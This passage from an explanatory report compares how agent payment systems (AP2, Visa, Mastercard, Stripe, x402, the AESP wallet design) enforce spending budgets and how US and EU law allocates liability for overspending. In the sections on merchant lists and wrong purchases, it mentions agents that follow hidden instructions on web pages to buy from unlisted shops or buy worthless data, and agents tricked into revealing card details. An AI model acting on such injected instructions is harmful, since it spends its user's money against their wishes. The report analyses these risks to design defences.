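The units could also cause mistakes. Payments under the protocol are in whole cents, so 27999 means $279.99, but the example budget of 1000.00 appears to be in dollars. If a developer enters a $100 budget as 10000 cents and the wallet reads the figure as dollars, the limit would be $10,000.

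Products built on the protocol may not enforce the budget yet. Farigate, a small vendor, sells a gate that verifies agents' mandates. The gate records budget and recurrence conditions as evidence but does not yet enforce them, though the company plans to add this. If an agent exceeded a user's $100 budget, the user could prove it, but the gate would not have stopped the overspending.

A payment company can also lose track of an agent's total spending when a customer changes a limit. Customers of Dakota, a payments company with its own system of mandates, once had to cancel a mandate and create another to change its limit, according to its documentation, *Amend a mandate*. The new mandate started with no recorded spending, so an agent that had used 9,000 of a monthly 10,000 could get a new limit of 20,000 and spend all of it, for a total of 29,000. Dakota now lets customers amend the existing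 mandate, which keeps the spending record, so the same agent would have 11,000 left.

Dakota also applies its cumulative caps to each payee separately, so a $100 cap with five permitted payees allows $500 in total. Dakota offers a cap for the mandate's whole lifetime, which suits a task better than a monthly allowance, but it would limit the survey's spending to $100 only if the agent paid a single payee.

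Agents can ask how much of their budget remains, but Dakota warns that this doesn't reserve the money, so another payment may use it first. Whether a payment goes through depends on a final check, and the payment is refused if the spending data are incomplete.

### Mastercard, Visa, Stripe and x402

Mastercard worked with Google to develop its own signed record, Verifiable Intent. A copy of the project's technical summary on Ecosyste.ms describes two modes much like Google's. A user who is present signs the final purchase with a key on their device, and that approval lasts about 15 minutes. A user who will be absent signs conditions that are valid for 24 hours to 30 days, and names the key the agent must use.

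An IETF draft by outside contributors lists the available payment conditions, including permitted payees, amount ranges, budgets and recurrence. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* adds that merchants can decide whether an absent user needs to confirm a purchase. At the specification's release, Mastercard had not yet built it into Agent Pay, its programme for purchases by agents, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*.

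Visa's Intelligent Commerce programme replaces the card number with a token for the agent. When Visa introduced it in 2025, the company said that users would set spending limits and conditions, and that Visa would receive details of each purchase so it could enforce them. Visa's separate Trusted Agent Protocol uses signatures to help merchants recognise genuine agents, but it doesn't cap their total spending.

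The card networks' joint standards body, EMVCo, has begun work on shared totals. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. If the first three orders cost $70 each, a fourth for $100 would exceed the limit by $10, even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. The issuer may know about every payment on the card, but it doesn't know which ones count toward the grocery allowance. Similarly, a provider that sees one API key used for five tasks doesn't know which spending belongs to which task.

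EMVCo proposes "Intent Services", a shared record that banks, merchants and others could consult and update as an agent makes purchases. It published the draft on 1 September 2026 and took comments until the end of the month. Adoption is voluntary, and Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* notes that subscription merchants have no new duties, although they will need a way to tell whether a later charge still fits the customer's instructions. American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa own EMVCo, so its draft is fairly good evidence that the card system lacks such a record today.

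Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens let a merchant charge a customer's saved payment method without seeing the card number. Each token specifies a seller, a maximum amount and an expiry time, and Stripe refuses charges above the maximum. The customer normally approves the purchase in the agent's app. The limit applies to each token separately, so five $100 tokens allow up to $500 unless the app that issues them keeps a total.

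The x402 protocol, from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, lets agents pay without a card. A server replies to a request with a price, and the agent's wallet signs a payment for that amount, usually in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value such as one dollar. The server, or a service acting for it, checks the payment before the server delivers the answer. In the basic version, the agent receives the exact price of each call before paying, so it doesn't have to estimate metered charges.

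The x402 payment protocol itself doesn't track what a task has cost. A wallet holding $100 can't pay out more than that unless something refills it, as automatic top-ups do for prepaid accounts, but enforcing a $100 budget on a wallet holding $10,000 requires separate software. No card issuer can reverse a mistaken x402 payment. x402 can work with AP2, which includes a sample in which an agent pays through x402 while the user is absent.

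| System | What the user approves | Who checks the amount | Running total | If the user is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AP2 | The purchase, or conditions for it | Wallet, and card network where involved | Only with the optional budget | The agent signs within the conditions |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | The purchase, or conditions for it | Whoever verifies the signed record | The conditions can include a budget | The agent signs, for up to 30 days |
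| Visa Intelligent Commerce | Limits and conditions | Visa and the card issuer | Depends on the controls in use | The agent uses its token within the limits |
| Stripe's tokens | Normally the purchase, in the agent's app | Stripe | For one token | The app decides whether to issue a token |
| x402 | Nothing for each payment, if the agent controls the wallet | The server or a service acting for it | None, apart from the wallet's balance | The wallet signs automatically |

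### AESP and the parent's budget

None of these payment systems prevents helpers from each receiving a full budget. Google's specification leaves delegation between agents for later. *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a preprint, proposes a wallet system for agents that covers such delegation. When a parent agent starts a helper, the software reserves the helper's limit from the parent's remaining budget and deducts the helper's spending from the parent's budget as well.

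If the research agent has already given five helpers $18 each, a sixth can't get $18, because only $10 of the $100 remains. A user must also approve every new helper, so an agent can't create one with its own spending rules.

Before signing a payment, the software runs eight checks, including checks on the amount, the time of day, the recipient and the daily, weekly and monthly budgets. It checks the budget and reserves the money in a single step. Once a signed payment has left the software, the money stays deducted from the budget even if no confirmation arrives, because the agent could still send the payment. These measures prevent the race between helpers and the late payment that broke the budget in Zhu and Wang's example.

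The remaining gaps concern how the user writes the rules. An agent can have several policies, and a payment needs to satisfy only one of them, so a carelessly broad policy allows payments that a narrower one would block. Wang also keeps a separate spending total for each combination of digital token and blockchain. A user who allows $100 in the same stablecoin on each of three blockchains has therefore allowed $300 in total.

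The eight checks matter only if the agent can't reach the signing function directly. The software also doesn't cover a card that the agent has saved elsewhere.

When a payment fails the checks, the software sends the user a request to approve or reject it. This helps with unusual but legitimate purchases, but a user who receives 50 requests in half an hour may start approving them without reading. The software doesn't yet limit how many it sends. The user can also freeze an agent, which blocks new signatures but doesn't recall payments the software has already signed.

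Wang plans to test the design on 1,000 synthetic attacks and 500 legitimate requests but hasn't reported results. The target is to block at least 90% of the attacks automatically while stopping or querying no more than 5% of the legitimate requests. About 950 of the attacks are designed to break at least one rule, so a program that correctly rejected every violation would block about 95%. In the other 50 or so, every payment follows the rules. In one type, the agent stays within its limit but spends the whole daily allowance in minutes.

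### Separate limits and unpaid bills

Each of these systems counts only the spending that goes through it, so a principal who uses several has a separate total for each. The battery survey might have a virtual card, Stripe tokens and an x402 wallet, each limited to $100. It could then cost $300 without exceeding any of the three limits.

Dividing the $100 between payment methods can leave some of it unused, as it does with separate keys. A better option is for every method to draw on one prepaid account that holds only $100 and has no overdraft. The account's balance then tracks what is left for the whole task, although hotel bills and other late charges can still push it below zero.

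Neither arrangement limits how much a cloud provider can bill. AWS and Google usually charge the card after the customer has used their services, so the issuer sees no charge while the agent is renting machines. If an agent runs up $6,500 on an account whose card has a $100 limit, the issuer will decline the charge, but the customer will still owe $6,500.

In the tyre shop case, the family's card declined Google's fifth charge, but the attacker had already used the services. A declined payment may eventually lead the provider to suspend the account, which would stop further spending, but this cut-off is also delayed.

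A card limit works for cloud services if the customer buys credit in advance and switches off automatic top-ups, and the provider stops service when the credit runs out. Otherwise, the customer needs a budget check in front of the cloud account as well as a limit on the card.

### Wrong purchases within the limit

In the shoe example, the agent could have spent $199 on the wrong size without exceeding the $200 limit. Google's protocol can prevent that mistake because the checkout mandate can name the exact product and quantity. It can also restrict the agent to chosen merchants. A merchant list blocks a purchase from an unlisted shop even if the agent follows hidden instructions on a web page to buy there.

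Such lists work when the user knows what to buy. Someone who asks for a survey of the home-battery market can't name the useful database records in advance, because finding them is part of the job. The user could approve a list of vendors, but a misled agent could still buy worthless records from one of them.

AP2 relies on the user's conditions to limit the damage if an injected instruction leads an agent to make a poor purchase. That is reasonable for one person with a $100 budget. But a company might run 500 such tasks a day, each with its own $100 budget. If 1% of the agents spent their whole budget on something useless, the company would lose $500 a day without any limit blocking a payment.

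The existing tests measure rule-breaking better than poor judgement. Each malicious call in Sharma and colleagues' tests differed from what the user's instruction required, and Wang's planned attacks mostly break a written rule too. To measure unsuitable purchases within a spending limit, a test would have to give agents a goal and a budget, mix misleading offers with genuine ones, and have people judge the purchases. The useful figures would be the share of the budget spent on unsuitable goods and how much that share rose when a seller tried to manipulate the agent.

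A signed mandate can make a wrong purchase harder to dispute, because the merchant can produce the user's conditions and a receipt, which together show that the agent had permission. If the shoes are merely the wrong colour, the user depends mostly on the shop's return policy. EU consumers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. That right generally ends for digital content once delivery has begun with the buyer's consent, so it may not help with a downloaded dataset.

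### When the law calls a charge unauthorised

Regulation E's exception for people to whom the consumer gave access applies even when they exceed their permission. If a relative or co-worker does so with a card, the CFPB's official commentary makes the consumer fully liable until the consumer tells the bank that the permission has ended.

The rule refers to a "person", and whether that includes software is still uncertain. If courts decide it does, a consumer who gives an agent a debit card for a $100 job would bear the whole amount if the agent spent $400.

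A stolen card number is a clearer case. The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person making it obtained the card details from the consumer through fraud. That probably covers payments by a thief who tricked an agent into revealing the details, though the wording predates agents. It is less likely to cover a purchase the agent makes itself after being tricked by a web page, because the agent had permission to pay.

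Regulation E also requires a bank to investigate errors that consumers report, generally within ten business days, or within up to 45 days if it credits the account in the meantime. But the rule covers only consumer accounts, so a company whose agents spend from a business account can't rely on it. Credit-card law gives businesses some protection against unauthorised use, but an organisation with ten or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to give it up.

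Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the payment provider. The provider's record that somebody used the card doesn't necessarily prove consent. The provider must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The payer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or all of it in cases of fraud or gross negligence.

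These rules could suit signed budgets well. If a user signs a €100 limit and the wallet lets through €400, the user can argue that they never consented to the other €300. Without a signed limit, the bank may reply that the user gave the agent the card and so agreed to whatever it bought. The bank may also argue that giving the agent the card was grossly negligent, particularly if its terms forbid sharing card details.

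PSD2 also covers card payments and direct debits whose exact amount the payer didn't know when authorising them. The payer can ask for a refund within eight weeks if the amount was more than they could reasonably have expected. This might help with an unexpectedly large hotel bill, but it would be difficult to use for a $199 purchase under a $200 limit, since the user had agreed to pay up to $200.

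### Refunds from cloud providers

Payment law mostly governs whether a bank must return money to its customer. Whether a customer owes a cloud bill also depends on their contract with the provider. AWS's customer agreement makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, except where AWS's own breach of the agreement caused it. Google cited its shared-responsibility model when it first refused to cancel the charges on the stolen Gemini key. Under terms like these, a customer can owe the charges a thief runs up with a valid key, though they probably wouldn't owe charges made with a stolen card number.

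If a customer wins a card dispute, the bank can return the payment but can't cancel the customer's contract with the cloud provider, so the provider may still demand the money or suspend the account.

| What happened | US consumer with a debit card | EU consumer |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies and uses the card number | Right to a refund, less a limited share of the loss | Right to a refund, usually less at most €50 |
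| An agent with permission to spend $100 spends $400 | Probably liable until the bank is told | Arguable, and stronger with a signed limit |
| An agent buys the wrong shoes within the limit | Depends mainly on the shop's return policy | Can usually cancel within 14 days |
| A thief uses a stolen cloud key | Provider's terms put the cost on the customer | Provider's terms put the cost on the customer |

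Customers can still ask the cloud provider to reduce the bill, and some succeed. AWS forgave most of the DN42 bill, but this was a concession that the next customer may not get. OpenAI's refunds for Codex and Sora users are more dependable because they follow a general policy, but they cover only overspending caused by delays in OpenAI's own balance updates.
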